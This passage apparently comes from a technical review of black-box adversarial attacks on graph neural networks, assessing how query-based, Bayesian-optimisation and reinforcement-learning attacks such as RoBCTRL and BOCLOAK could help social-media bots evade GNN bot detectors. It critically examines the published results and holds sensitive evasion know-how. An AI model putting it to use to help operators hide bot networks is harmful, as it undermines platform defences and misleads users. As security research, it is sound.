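An attacker who sees only the detector's labels can start with a change much larger than needed, then search for the smallest one that still works. Ten human connections change the toy bot's label from "bot" to "human". Five also give "human", two give "bot", and three give "human", so the attacker learns in four queries that three connections are the minimum.

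The label-only attack by Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, extends this idea to many possible edges at once. It targets graph classifiers, which assign one label to a whole graph, for example to a molecule. The attack represents a set of edits as a vector $\Theta$ with one number between 0 and 1 for each pair of nodes, and it flips a pair if its number is at least 0.5. The distance to the decision boundary in the direction of $\Theta$ is

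$$g(\Theta)=\min\left\{\lambda>0 : f\big(h(A,\lambda\,\Theta/\|\Theta\|)\big)\neq y_0\right\}$$

where $h$ applies the edits to the graph $A$, $f$ is the hidden classifier and $y_0$ is the original label. The attacker can find $g$ by binary search, because every query shows which side of the boundary a graph is on.

A short distance doesn't guarantee few edits, since many numbers could lie just above 0.5. Mu and colleagues therefore minimise a different quantity $p(\Theta)$, which adds up how far the numbers at the boundary exceed 0.5. The attack then proceeds as follows:

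1. Divide the graph into clusters of closely connected nodes. Try random edits within clusters, then between them, then anywhere, and keep the smallest set that changes the label.
2. Shift $\Theta$ slightly in a random direction and scale the result so that $p$ is the same as before. Query this graph once. If the label has changed, the new direction reaches the boundary sooner and is an improvement.
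3. Repeat step 2 for 100 random directions and average the answers into an estimated gradient.
4. Move $\Theta$ in the direction that lowers $p$, then return to step 2.

The single query in step 2 gives only the sign of the change, which is enough for the update. Measuring $p$ itself would take a binary search each time. On one dataset, using only the sign reduced the number of queries to 14% of what the attack would otherwise have used.

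Mu and colleagues tested the attack on graphs from images (COIL), molecules (NCI1) and networks of actors who appeared in the same films (IMDB). It averaged between 1,621 and 1,822 queries per graph. An average IMDB graph has 20 nodes and about 190 possible edges, so the attack used nearly ten queries per possible edge. The ratio was about seven for COIL and four for NCI1. At these ratios, a bot that could connect to any of a million accounts would need four to ten million queries.

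Most of those queries refined an attack that had already succeeded. The initial search in step 1 took only 175 to 437 queries and changed the labels of 79% to 89% of the graphs. On COIL, the later steps roughly halved the average number of edits, from 8.9 to 4.3. They brought no such reduction on the other two datasets, but the averages cover only successful attacks, and those taken after refinement may include harder graphs.

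The attacker in these experiments can also edit any edge. On IMDB, the average successful attack added 8.5 edges and removed 12, in graphs with about 97 edges. A bot operator couldn't remove connections between other people, so neither the success rates nor the query counts apply directly to bots.

### Learning which query to send next

Bayesian optimisation saves queries by fitting a small statistical model to the detector's earlier answers. The model predicts the result of each possible change and the uncertainty of that prediction, and the attacker uses both to choose the next query. A change with a predicted score drop of 0.12 ± 0.10 may be a better query than one with a drop of 0.15 ± 0.01, because the actual drop could be much larger and the answer would reduce the model's uncertainty more.

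GRABNEL, from Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, applies this to graph classifiers. The attacker sees class probabilities and tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}=\ln p_{\text{wrong}}-\ln p_{\text{correct}}$$

which becomes positive when the classifier makes a mistake. For the toy bot's four scores, this loss would be −1.39, −0.51, −0.08 and +0.20.

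GRABNEL describes each edited graph by counting the kinds of neighbourhood it contains. This step resembles message passing but has no parameters to train. A Bayesian linear regression then predicts the loss from the counts. The regression only has to predict how edits to one graph affect the loss, so it can learn from far fewer examples than the substitutes in transfer attacks, which have to classify accounts in general. All of its examples come from the detector under attack.

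GRABNEL divides its queries into stages, one for each edge in the budget. With 120 queries and three edges, each stage would have 40 queries. In each stage, a genetic algorithm creates many candidate graphs, and GRABNEL uses the regression to choose which ones to send to the detector. It keeps the best edit and moves to the next stage only if the detector's classification is still the same, so it doesn't alter more edges than necessary. It can also undo an earlier edit.

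The genetic algorithm is based on the assumption that if changing one edge works well, changing another edge that shares an endpoint with it will probably work too. This would help a bot operator very little, because every edge the operator can change for a single bot has that bot as an endpoint, so the assumption gives no reason to choose one over another.

QUGIA, the attack in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, applies Bayesian ideas to the features of new nodes. It connects a new node to a target and some of the target's neighbours, then copies the target's features. Next it changes a fixed number of features to the opposite end of their range and queries the model. It keeps the new combination if the loss improves, and it maintains a probability for each feature that guides the next choice. (As printed, the update rule raises the probability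 of a feature when adding it failed to improve the loss, which seems to be the reverse of what the method intends.)

Copying the target helps the new node pass defences that remove connections between dissimilar nodes. With new nodes equal to 5% of the graph, QUGIA lowered accuracy on Cora to 81.5% for ordinary GNNs and 81.8% for defended ones. G2A2C, an older query-based attack with the same limit on queries per node, left accuracy at 95.3% and 98.2%. QUGIA also beat several gradient attacks, even though those attacks used substitute models with the same architecture as the model under attack.

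These accuracies probably don't cover all the test nodes. Ordinary GNNs misclassify about 15% to 18% of nodes in Cora without any attack, according to Zhao and Zhang, so 98.2% accuracy after an attack would be implausible. If the figures count only nodes the model classified correctly before the attack, QUGIA flipped 18.5% of them with about 135 new nodes. QUGIA is also designed to cause any errors it can across the graph. For a bot detector, that would include making humans look like bots, which doesn't help an operator hide.

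### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it according to the results of its actions. Researchers model the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how actions change the state. In an attack on the toy detector, the state would be the bot's current connections, and an action would add one more. The reward could be the drop in score, which is 0.175 for the first connection to a human, 0.105 for the second and 0.07 for the third. An episode ends when the verdict changes or the budget runs out.

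Q-learning estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including the rewards that can follow later. After each action, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new state, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With no discount, the correct value for the first human connection is 0.35, the total drop over all three steps.

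Learning is slower with label-only queries because the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. Suppose all values start at zero, $\eta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. After one successful episode, only the third connection has a nonzero value, which is 1. A second such episode gives the second connection a value of 0.9, and a third gives the first connection 0.81, so the agent has to reach the goal three times before it learns that the first step was useful.

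A real graph has too many states to store a value for each, so a neural network estimates the values. RL-S2V, the reinforcement learning attack that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this approach for edge edits. It chooses an edge by choosing one node and then the other. In TwiBot-22, that replaces one choice among a trillion ordered pairs with two choices among a million accounts. Splitting the choice would not help a bot operator, because one end of the edge is always the bot.

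RL-S2V trains on a separate set of graphs so that it can attack new ones without further training. Wan and colleagues object that this training requires many queries. In tests by Mu and colleagues, RL-S2V used about as many queries as their own attack but succeeded on 75% of NCI1 graphs, compared with 92% for their attack. On IMDB, RL-S2V took 7,291 seconds per graph, while their attack took 109.

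#### From edges to new nodes

Later work moved from editing edges to injecting nodes. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used Q-learning to poison the training data with fake nodes that had fake labels. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) studied evasion instead and replaced Q-learning with an actor-critic method.

An actor-critic method trains two networks. The actor assigns a probability to each action, and the critic predicts the total reward from the current state. If the critic predicts a total reward of 0.25 but the chosen actions achieve 0.35, the difference of 0.10 is called the advantage. Because it is positive, training raises the probability the actor assigns to those actions.

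G2A2C, from *Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022), uses this method to choose the features of a new node and then its edges. The paper reports good results on eight datasets and against four types of GNN. The attack doesn't use a substitute model, which could introduce errors. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) criticises G2A2C for pursuing a global attack instead of adapting to each target and the label the attacker wants.

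TEANI, the 2025 attack by Zhao and Zhang, builds the new node through a series of actions, each of which adds one feature. The state contains the target's neighbourhood and the unfinished node. The reward is the resulting increase in the model's loss on the target, plus a bonus if the label changes. The attack requires score queries because an attacker can't calculate the loss from a label alone.

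TEANI trains its actor with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the actor. With the paper's settings, PPO stops rewarding further increases once an action's probability has risen by 10%, for example from 20% to 22%. This limit makes training more stable when the rewards are noisy. An additional loss term keeps the new node similar to its target, which makes the node less conspicuous.

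TEANI raised a GCN's error rate on Cora from 18.4% to 59.7% by adding one node and one edge, compared with 36.3% for G2A2C. If the attack corrected no existing errors, it flipped about 51% of the GCN's correct predictions. With five new nodes, fewer than 10% of targets kept their correct label.

#### The July 2026 attack

TIRBA, which Lan and Yuan published in July 2026, returns to the actor-critic method but lets the features and edges of the new node influence each other. Its main addition is a hint about which features to use. The attack finds the target's second most probable class, averages the features of accessible nodes in that class, and steers the new node towards this average. With only two classes, the second most probable class for a detected bot is always "human", so the hint would be the average human profile.

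In the ablation tests, removing this hint weakened the attack more than removing any other component. TIRBA also measures the loss against the model's original prediction, so an attacker doesn't need the true labels that most attacks on bot detectors require.

Lan and Yuan compared TIRBA with G2A2C and several other attacks, but not with TEANI. The TIRBA and TEANI papers both report results for the same three citation networks and the same three types of model, and in every case the attack adds one node and one edge. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the error rate.

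| Graph | Model | TEANI | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 41 | 44 |
| | GAT | 42 | 30 |
| | APPNP | 25 | 37 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 36 | 42 |
| | GAT | 43 | 33 |
| | APPNP | 24 | 32 |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 34 | 37 |
| | GAT | 21 | 28 |
| | APPNP | 21 | 30 |

The averages are 32 points for TEANI and 35 for TIRBA. The papers used separately trained models, and the error rates before the attacks differ by up to 16 points, so this small gap isn't good evidence that TIRBA is better.

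TIRBA had its highest success rate on PubMed, where it raised a GAT's error rate from 24% to 94%. But adding a random new node raised the error rate to 63%, so much of the increase didn't require a sophisticated attack. On the other three graphs, random nodes added at most about six percentage points.

In the same experiments, PGD, a gradient attack, caused more errors than G2A2C in 10 of the 16 combinations of graph and model, but TIRBA caused more than either in all 16. An attack that learns from the detector's answers doesn't always beat one that uses gradients, and the search method matters a great deal.

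### Queries, budgets and results compared

The table summarises the main attacks. For RL-S2V, it gives the results from the tests by Mu and colleagues.

| Attack | Answers used | Number of queries | What changes | Graphs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V (2018) | Labels | About 1,700 to 1,800 per graph | Edges | Images, films, molecules | 75% success on NCI1 |
| Label-only attack by Mu and colleagues (2021) | Labels | About 1,600 to 1,800 per graph | Edges | Images, films, molecules | 92% success on NCI1 |
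| Cluster Attack (2021) | Scores | About 1,700 to 8,600 per target | New nodes, one edge per target | Three citation networks, Reddit | 59% to 100% success on citations, 12% to 15% on Reddit |
| GRABNEL (2021) | Scores | Fixed limit per graph | Edges or new nodes | Several kinds, including the spread of fake news on Twitter | Fewer queries than RL-S2V, according to Wan and colleagues |
| QUGIA (2025) | Scores | No total in the main text | New nodes, 1% to 5% of the graph | Six citation datasets | Accuracy of 74% to 84% with 5% new nodes |
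| TEANI (2025) | Scores | Not reported | One new node and edge | Three citation networks | 21 to 43 points more errors |
| TIRBA (2026) | Scores | Not reported | One new node and edge | Four citation networks | 28 to 70 points more errors |

Query counts are missing, so we can't tell whether the newest attacks are more efficient or use more queries. TEANI must query the detector after choosing each feature to calculate the reward. If it chose ten features per episode and trained for 1,000 episodes, it would use 10,000 queries to inject a node with ten features and one edge.

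Few of these experiments concern social media. GRABNEL's test on the spread of fake news is the closest to bot detection, and Wan and colleagues believed it was the first of its kind. But a fake-news classifier classifies the whole graph of users spreading an item, while a bot detector classifies one account within a much larger graph. In the Reddit experiment, the model assigned posts to communities. None of the datasets used for Cluster Attack, QUGIA, TEANI, TIRBA or the attack by Mu and colleagues contains labelled bots.

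Bot detectors such as BotRGCN also distinguish between types of edge, which most of these attacks ignore. *Top K Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Attacks on Heterogeneous Graph Node Classification* (2024) proposes a reinforcement learning attack for graphs with several types of node and edge and describes black-box attacks on such graphs as largely overlooked.

### Why a platform is harder to query than a citation graph

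In these experiments, the attacker queries the detector by submitting an edited copy of the graph, while the original stays the same. A social platform doesn't let outsiders do this. To learn how its detector would judge a bot with a new follow, the bot's operator has to make the bot follow another account on the platform.

Every trial then changes a public account. Testing 1,800 sets of connections would make the bot follow and unfollow people repeatedly, which might give it away even if each set looked harmless. Wan and colleagues mention the risk of detection as one reason to limit the number of queries.

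If the operator could see only suspensions, the answers would also be label-only, late and unreliable. Even with one reliable answer per day, 1,800 queries for a single bot would take almost five years. Most of these queries couldn't run in parallel on the same account, because an account has only one set of connections at a time. Using other accounts would be faster, but the same follow has different effects on accounts with different neighbours.

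The account and the detector may also change between answers. Suppose the toy bot's own suspicion value drops from 0.9 to 0.8 while the operator waits, perhaps because the account has aged. Its score then falls from 0.80 to 0.77 without any new connection. An operator who assumes that the detector and the account are fixed would wrongly attribute the drop to the latest follow.

Bot detectors could be easier to attack in some ways than models trained on citation graphs such as Cora. Cluster Attack needs 1,433 queries to try every feature on Cora once, while BotRGCN uses only 17 numerical and categorical properties besides text. A bot's operator can't control several of these properties, but searching the rest would take few queries. Text is harder because the operator has to write something that produces the desired vector.

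Success rates on citation networks may not carry over to bot detection either. Cora has seven classes, so an untargeted attack succeeds if the model chooses any of the six wrong ones, whereas a bot must be classified as human. Whether that is harder depends on how close the bot is to the decision boundary, which can't be learned from those results.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening*, consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can send queries, and they design an attack that uses none. Li et al. (2025), in *Practicable Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, allow queries but assume they are scarce. Their reinforcement learning agent trains on several instances of the attack and pools the experience, so it needs fewer interactions with each. An agent attacking a bot detector could also train on a substitute detector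 and save its few real queries for the end, but it would then learn the substitute's errors.

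## What has reinforcement learning achieved against bot and fake-news detectors?

A few researchers have trained reinforcement learning agents on social media data instead of citation graphs. The agents get feedback from a simulated platform or from a model that the attacker owns, so they can train without querying a real platform. The most ambitious of these attacks on GNN bot detectors is RoBCTRL, which lowered some detectors' accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. But accuracy can also drop sharply when a detector labels more humans as bots, even if no bots evade it, and some of RoBCTRL's largest effects may be of this kind.

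### Evolving bots that act like humans

The earliest precursor used evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2019) represents an account's history as a string with one letter for each tweet, reply or retweet. Its genetic algorithm, GenBot, starts with 30 identical groups of artificial bots, and each bot has 2,000 actions. In every generation, GenBot changes some actions at random, swaps pieces between bots and groups, and keeps changes that make a group more like one of real people. It measures this similarity by the longest sequences of actions that members of a group share, because bots running the same program tend to repeat one another.

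"Social fingerprinting", an existing detector that also looks for long shared sequences, had an F1 score of 0.923 on ordinary bots and 0.298 on bots evolved for 20,000 generations. GenBot received no feedback from this detector, but it optimised nearly the same statistic the detector uses, an advantage that most black-box attackers lack.

A second detector, based on the content of posts, did slightly better on the evolved bots, with an F1 score of 0.480 instead of 0.435. Cresci and colleagues count this as evasion too, but the detector's recall was 36% on both kinds of bot, so evolving the bots hadn't helped them evade it. The evolved bots also acted too randomly. Their sequences had almost the maximum possible entropy, while human sequences averaged 80% of the maximum, so a new detector could easily find them.

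### Learning from being caught

*Socialbots on Fire* (Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee, 2021) describes a bot trained to gain influence while avoiding removal. One agent chooses the type of activity (tweet, retweet, reply or mention), and a second chooses which user to approach as a possible follower. The detector is a random forest, a combination of many decision trees. It uses ten counts and ratios of activities, ignores text and connections, and has an F1 score of almost 90%.

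The detector checks the bot after every 20 actions. If it flags the bot, the platform removes it and the episode ends. The rewards depend on how many people the bot's followers could reach, so a bot that gets caught loses its future rewards. The feedback is label-only and the penalty is realistic, since the agent learns that a pattern of activity is suspicious only by losing an account.

Each training episode lasted at most 60 steps, which allows about three checks. In tests on 90 real news-sharing networks, 98% of the trained bots survived until they had gained every user as a follower. That took about 2,000 steps, or 100 checks. When standard methods for picking influential users replaced the second agent, survival fell to 64% and 56%.

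These results show that removal alone can be enough feedback to learn from, at least when the simulation can replace lost bots without penalty. Followers are also easy to gain in the simulation. Any user follows the bot after one interaction or, in some cases, three, so the follow-back constraint adds only a small delay. Since the detector doesn't use connections, the experiment can't show how the method would perform against a GNN. Le and colleagues chose not to test the method on Botometer, a popular bot detection service, to reduce the risk of misuse.

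### Three agents against fake-news detectors

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) presented the first attack of this kind on a GNN in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*. They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who attacked bot detectors. The detectors classify news posts in a bipartite graph of users and the posts they shared. The attacker controls three kinds of account: bots that have shared one post, "cyborgs" (accounts run partly by software) that have shared more than ten, and paid crowd workers who have shared more than 20 posts, all of them real news.

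A separate Q-learning agent controls each kind of account and makes those accounts share more posts. The attacker knows the detector's architecture but not its parameters, so it uses a GNN of the same type as a substitute. Once the agents have used up their budgets, they all receive +1 for each target that the substitute misclassifies and −1 for each that it classifies correctly.

The main experiments used an indirect attack, in which accounts that had already shared the target post then shared other posts. This changes the vectors of the target's neighbours instead of the target's own connections. On the Politifact dataset, the attacker could add 350 shares. The table gives the percentage of fake target posts that each model labelled real after the attack.

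| Model | Overall error rate without attack | Random shares by the same accounts | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 13 | 45 | 92 |
| GAT | 14 | 14 | 33 |
| GraphSAGE | 20 | 13 | 28 |

The agents clearly beat random sharing, but the rates include posts that the models had already misclassified before the attack. The first column gives only a rough idea of how many, because it combines real and fake posts. Against GAT and GraphSAGE, the true effect may be below 20 percentage points. In trying to make the GCN classify real Politifact posts as fake, the agents reached 31%, less than the 38% from injecting average-looking users.

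Wang, Dou and colleagues don't describe training a separate detector to attack, so these results may come from the same models that supplied the rewards. If so, the agents had direct label-only access to the models they attacked, and the experiment doesn't test transfer.

### How RoBCTRL works

Yang and colleagues applied this three-agent design to bot detection and dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. Their method, RoBCTRL, controls 150 accounts from the dataset: 100 automated bots with sparse profiles and few connections, and 50 cyborg bots with fuller profiles and more connections. It also creates 50 "evolving" bots that imitate real people's profiles.

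#### Generating the profiles

The evolving bots come from a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise. In training, the attacker mixes noise into the feature vector $x_0$ of a real account:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar a_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar a_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar a_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so later steps are noisier. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $x_0$ by minimizing the squared error.

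To create a bot, the attacker takes a human account's features, adds a limited amount of noise and uses the network to remove it. If $\bar a_t$ is 0.96, for example, the noisy version keeps 98% of each original value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. This produces a near copy of the account, whereas starting from pure noise would lose the person's individual traits.

The method outputs a vector of features and has no step that turns it into a biography or posts. Yang and colleagues also don't report how often the detectors flag the 50 generated accounts, although the method is meant to help those accounts avoid detection.

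#### Choosing the edges

The attack then adds edges between its bots and a set of target accounts:

1. Take a target and describe the current state by the target's vector and a summary of the whole graph.
2. Let each of the three agents propose one of its bots to connect to the target.
3. Pick one proposal according to fixed probabilities and add that edge.
4. Run the substitute, a GCN, and give a reward of +1 if it misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't.
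5. Update all three agents and move on to the next target.

The printed algorithm records the same reward for all three proposals, although the attack carries out only one of them. The other two agents therefore get credit or blame for an edge they didn't choose. The agents can also earn +1 for an edge that had no effect if the GCN had already misclassified the target. Both problems make it harder for the agents to learn which edges work.

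RoBCTRL is a transfer attack that makes no queries to the hidden detector. Every reward depends on the GCN's predictions, so the agents learn the GCN's decision boundary rather than the hidden detector's. Yang and colleagues nevertheless motivate RoBCTRL by the need for query-efficient attacks that infer a hidden detector's boundary.

#### Summarising the graph

The basic version summarises the graph by averaging all the account vectors, which hides differences between communities. An extended version uses state abstraction, which replaces a detailed state with a simpler one that keeps the useful distinctions. This version sorts the accounts into a tree of communities and computes a separate weighted average for each community.

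The best tree is the one with the lowest structural entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty remains about the graph's structure. A community $c$ inside a larger group $p$ contributes

$$H(c)=-\frac{g_c}{\mathrm{vol}(V)}\,\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(c)}{\mathrm{vol}(p)}$$

where $g_c$ is the number of edges that leave the community and $\mathrm{vol}$ adds up the number of connections of each account in a group. Suppose a graph with a total volume of 20 splits into two halves of 10. If two edges cross between the halves, each half contributes 0.1. If eight edges cross, each contributes 0.4. Minimising the sum over the whole tree therefore favours communities with many internal edges and few external ones. Since the attack keeps adding edges, it rebuilds the tree at regular intervals.

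### Accuracy before and after the attack

The experiments cover six general-purpose GNNs and four graphs. MGTAB-Large has the same labelled accounts as MGTAB, plus 400,000 unlabelled ones, but only about a seventh as many edges. Yang and colleagues train the detectors on clean data, so these are evasion attacks, although they call the altered graphs "poisoned". The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, in percent.

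| Detector | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | MGTAB-Large | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 91.8 → 63.2 | 79.1 → 71.9 | 83.3 → 70.8 | 78.5 → 76.1 |
| GAT | 92.0 → 48.2 | 85.5 → 54.1 | 83.4 → 72.2 | 73.0 → 72.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 95.1 → 56.6 | 85.4 → 84.0 | 86.5 → 84.6 | 85.7 → 83.4 |
| AirGNN | 94.4 → 45.2 | 72.7 → 55.3 | 81.9 → 72.1 | 72.4 → 72.2 |
| APPNP | 94.6 → 49.3 | 76.2 → 65.1 | 84.0 → 72.2 | 83.7 → 77.1 |
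| SGC | 92.0 → 53.3 | 78.4 → 69.1 | 81.8 → 72.0 | 75.8 → 74.1 |
| Budget, as a share of existing edges | 15% (2,100 edges) | 4% (9,100) | 4% (9,300) | 0.35% (6,000) |

The average loss is 41 points on Cresci-15, 13 on TwiBot-20, 9 on MGTAB-Large and 2 on MGTAB. Yang and colleagues attribute the small losses on MGTAB to the graph's density, and GraphSAGE's resistance on the two large graphs to its sampling of neighbours.

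The GCN detector lost less accuracy than any other detector on Cresci-15, and far less than GAT on TwiBot-20, even though it has the same architecture as the substitute, which should make it the easiest to attack. As in the transfer experiments with MonTi, knowing the detector's architecture seems to help the attacker little.

The elaborate profiles also added little. With automated bots alone, RoBCTRL lowered the detectors' scores on Cresci-15 by an average of 35 points. Adding the cyborg bots raised the drop to 38 points, and adding the generated ones raised it to 41. On TwiBot-20, the generated bots contributed about one point. The diffusion model is the paper's most novel component, but connecting ordinary bots to the targets caused most of the drop.

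The attack also visibly changed the Cresci-15 graph. Its largest connected part grew from 1,275 accounts to 1,778 because the new edges connected about 500 previously separate accounts to it, although Yang and colleagues emphasise that the altered graphs keep a similar distribution of connections.

### Did the bots escape?

RoBCTRL's objective, like accuracy, does not distinguish between bots that the detector labels as human and humans that it labels as bots, although only the first kind of error helps an operator hide bots.

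After the attack, the GCN's accuracy on Cresci-15 was 63.17%, which is what a detector would get by labelling every account a bot, since 63.2% of the accounts are bots. On TwiBot-20, where 56% of the accounts are bots, GAT and AirGNN had accuracies of 54% and 55% after the attack. These detectors may have become useless because they labelled every account a bot, in which case their recall on bots would have risen to 100%.

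The toy detector shows how this could happen. A human with a value of 0.1 and one neighbour at 0.1 has a score of 0.1. After two bots with a value of 0.9 connect to that person, the score rises to (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.5, and the detector labels the person a bot. Yang and colleagues found that the attack increased the share of connections that link humans to bots, which they interpret as bots blending in, but those connections also give humans more bot neighbours.

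Accuracy gives only a wide range for the share of bots that escaped detection. If the test accounts have the same mix of bots and genuine accounts as the full dataset, the attacked GCN missed between 0% and 58% of the bots in Cresci-15, and AirGNN missed between 28% and 87%. AirGNN must have missed some because its accuracy fell below the share of accounts that are bots. At least a few of the attacks on Cresci-15 therefore hid bots.

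On MGTAB and MGTAB-Large, 73% of the labelled accounts are human, so a detector can reach 73% accuracy by labelling every account human. GAT and AirGNN had about that accuracy on MGTAB before the attack, so they may have been catching hardly any bots. Their losses of 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points are therefore not evidence of robustness. On MGTAB-Large, the accuracy of five detectors fell from 82–84% to 71–72%. This could mean that every bot escaped detection, but many other combinations of errors would give the same accuracy.

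Yang and colleagues chose accuracy because they considered the datasets well balanced and expected other measures to decline similarly. Both reasons are weak, because MGTAB has nearly three humans for every bot and recall on bots could rise while accuracy falls. If they had published recall on bots before and after each attack, readers could tell which of these attacks hid bots.

### The comparison with gradient attacks

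The results for other attacks on the Cresci-15 GCN seem to support the claim that gradients are of no use to a black-box attacker.

| Attack | Accuracy of the GCN |
|---|---|
| None | 91.77 |
| Topology attack (gradients, whole graph) | 91.02 |
| FGA (gradients, chosen targets) | 90.65 |
| IGA (integrated gradients, chosen targets) | 90.65 |
| Random edges | 89.15 |
| DICE (heuristic rewiring) | 87.66 |
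| RoBCTRL | 63.17 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of FGA and IGA because both attack chosen accounts. If a tenth of the 5,301 accounts are in the test set, FGA's loss of 1.1 points corresponds to about six accounts. FGA might have flipped the classification of every target and still barely lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues do not report how many accounts FGA and IGA targeted or how often they succeeded.

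This explanation doesn't apply to the topology attack, which uses gradients to damage the whole graph and did even worse. All three gradient attacks also did less damage than random edges, and not only against the GCN. Across the six detectors, random edges lowered scores on Cresci-15 by an average of 3.4 points, while the gradient attacks lowered them by 0.6 or less. Either the gradients were misleading on this sparse graph, or the gradient attacks made fewer edits or different kinds of edits. The paper doesn't give the attacks' budgets, so it's impossible to tell which.

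The random baseline is also at a disadvantage on TwiBot-20, where only 5% of the accounts have labels. If it draws both ends of each edge from the whole graph, as its description suggests, only about one edge in ten touches a labelled account, whereas every RoBCTRL edge ends at a target. Much of RoBCTRL's advantage on this dataset could come from attaching edges to the accounts being evaluated, which requires no learning.

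A fairer test would give every method the same 200 bots, the same targets and the same number of edges. Comparing the agents with random choice under those rules would show what they had learned, much as the random shares did in the fake-news experiments. Comparing them with PR-BCD, limited to the same edges and using the same GCN, would show whether rewards work better than gradients. Memory would not be an obstacle, although Yang and colleagues cite it as a reason for omitting gradient attacks from their tests on the larger graphs.

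### Repeated runs tell a different story

The main results come from a single random seed. A later experiment on the effect of state abstraction repeats the attack and reports averages with standard deviations. Its results for the version without state abstraction differ enough from the main results to change the conclusion. The table compares the accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Detector | Cresci-15: main | Cresci-15: repeated | MGTAB: main | MGTAB: repeated |
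|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 29 | 18 | 2 | 11 |
| GAT | 44 | 13 | 1 | 10 |
| GraphSAGE | 39 | 15 | 2 | 11 |
| AirGNN | 49 | 17 | 0 | 11 |
| APPNP | 45 | 15 | 7 | 32 |
| SGC | 39 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 41 | 15 | 2 | 13 |

In the main results, RoBCTRL greatly reduces detection accuracy on the sparse graph but barely affects it on the dense one, MGTAB. In the repeated runs, the average losses on the two graphs are nearly the same, which also weakens density as an explanation. Part of the change on MGTAB comes from the detectors. GAT's accuracy before the attack was 73.0% in the main results and 84.4% in the repeated runs, so the second GAT had more accuracy to lose.

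Chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences between the main results and the repeated runs. After the attack, AirGNN's accuracy on Cresci-15 was 45% in the main results but averaged 77% in the repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The repeated runs may have used a different edge budget, but Yang and colleagues don't specify it. In a third set of results, averaged over five runs with the original budget, the GCN's accuracy on Cresci-15 was 65%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. This supports the main figure of 63% for this one detector, but also shows that the attack's effect varies widely from run to run.

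State abstraction made the attack slightly stronger in all 12 combinations of graph and detector. It lowered accuracy by a further one to two points in most of them and shortened the attack by about 5% on average. Most of these gains are smaller than the standard deviations, so they are weak evidence at best.

RoBCTRL appears to degrade ordinary GNNs that it has never queried, by around 10 to 20 points in most of the repeated runs. Yang and colleagues didn't test it on the specialised bot detectors BotRGCN, Simple-HGN or RGT, so its effect on them is unknown. Those detectors use the direction of follows, but RoBCTRL ignores both that direction and the follow-back constraint. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that such constraints can fundamentally limit which existing attacks apply to real platforms.

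## Is the missing gradient or the limited control over edges the greater obstacle?

Someone attacking a hidden bot detector can't compute its gradients and can't make strangers follow a bot. Yang and colleagues name both as reasons why existing attacks on GNNs don't carry over to bots. The BOCLOAK paper, which Mukherjee and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026, comes closest to separating the two. They ran the same attacks with and without limits on edges, while keeping the attacker's access to the detector the same. The gradient attacks collapse once the limits apply, which suggests that limited control over edges is the greater obstacle. But the collapse may be partly due to nobody having adapted those attacks to the limits.

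### One edge, fifty targets

For each detector, Mukherjee and colleagues sampled 50 bots that it had correctly identified. They attacked one bot at a time and restored the original graph between attacks. Under "domain constraints", an attack could not give the target new human followers, and new edges had to be plausible given the ages of the accounts. Without these constraints, an attack could rewire the target's edges freely.

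Besides Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD, the comparison includes GOttack, a 2025 attack by four of the five people who developed BOCLOAK. GOttack uses orbits, which are positions in small patterns of connections, such as the centre or the tip of a star. It looks for a position that makes a good attachment point for many targets, so it doesn't need a new pattern for each. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) classes it among heuristics that use the graph's structure as an auxiliary score. In several groups of tests by Ngo and colleagues, its average rank was between 2.6 and 4.1, so it is competitive but not clearly the best.

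The table shows flip rates in percent for a budget of one edge, first without the constraints and then with them. "Random" adds permitted edges at random.

| Dataset | Attack | GAT | BotRGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | Nettack | 95.5 → 8.2 | 94.7 → 4.3 |
| | FGA | 94.8 → 8.5 | 96.9 → 4.0 |
| | PR-BCD | 95.0 → 8.8 | 96.4 → 4.1 |
| | GOttack | 95.0 → 7.6 | 98.5 → 3.6 |
| | Random | – → 5.3 | – → 8.7 |
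| | BOCLOAK | 95.3 → 93.1 | 99.3 → 99.3 |
| TwiBot-22 | Nettack | 81.2 → 13.5 | 79.8 → 9.3 |
| | FGA | 73.8 → 12.3 | 71.9 → 4.0 |
| | PR-BCD | 73.9 → 13.5 | 75.8 → 8.7 |
| | GOttack | 82.1 → 11.4 | 84.3 → 6.9 |
| | Random | – → 6.7 | – → 5.1 |
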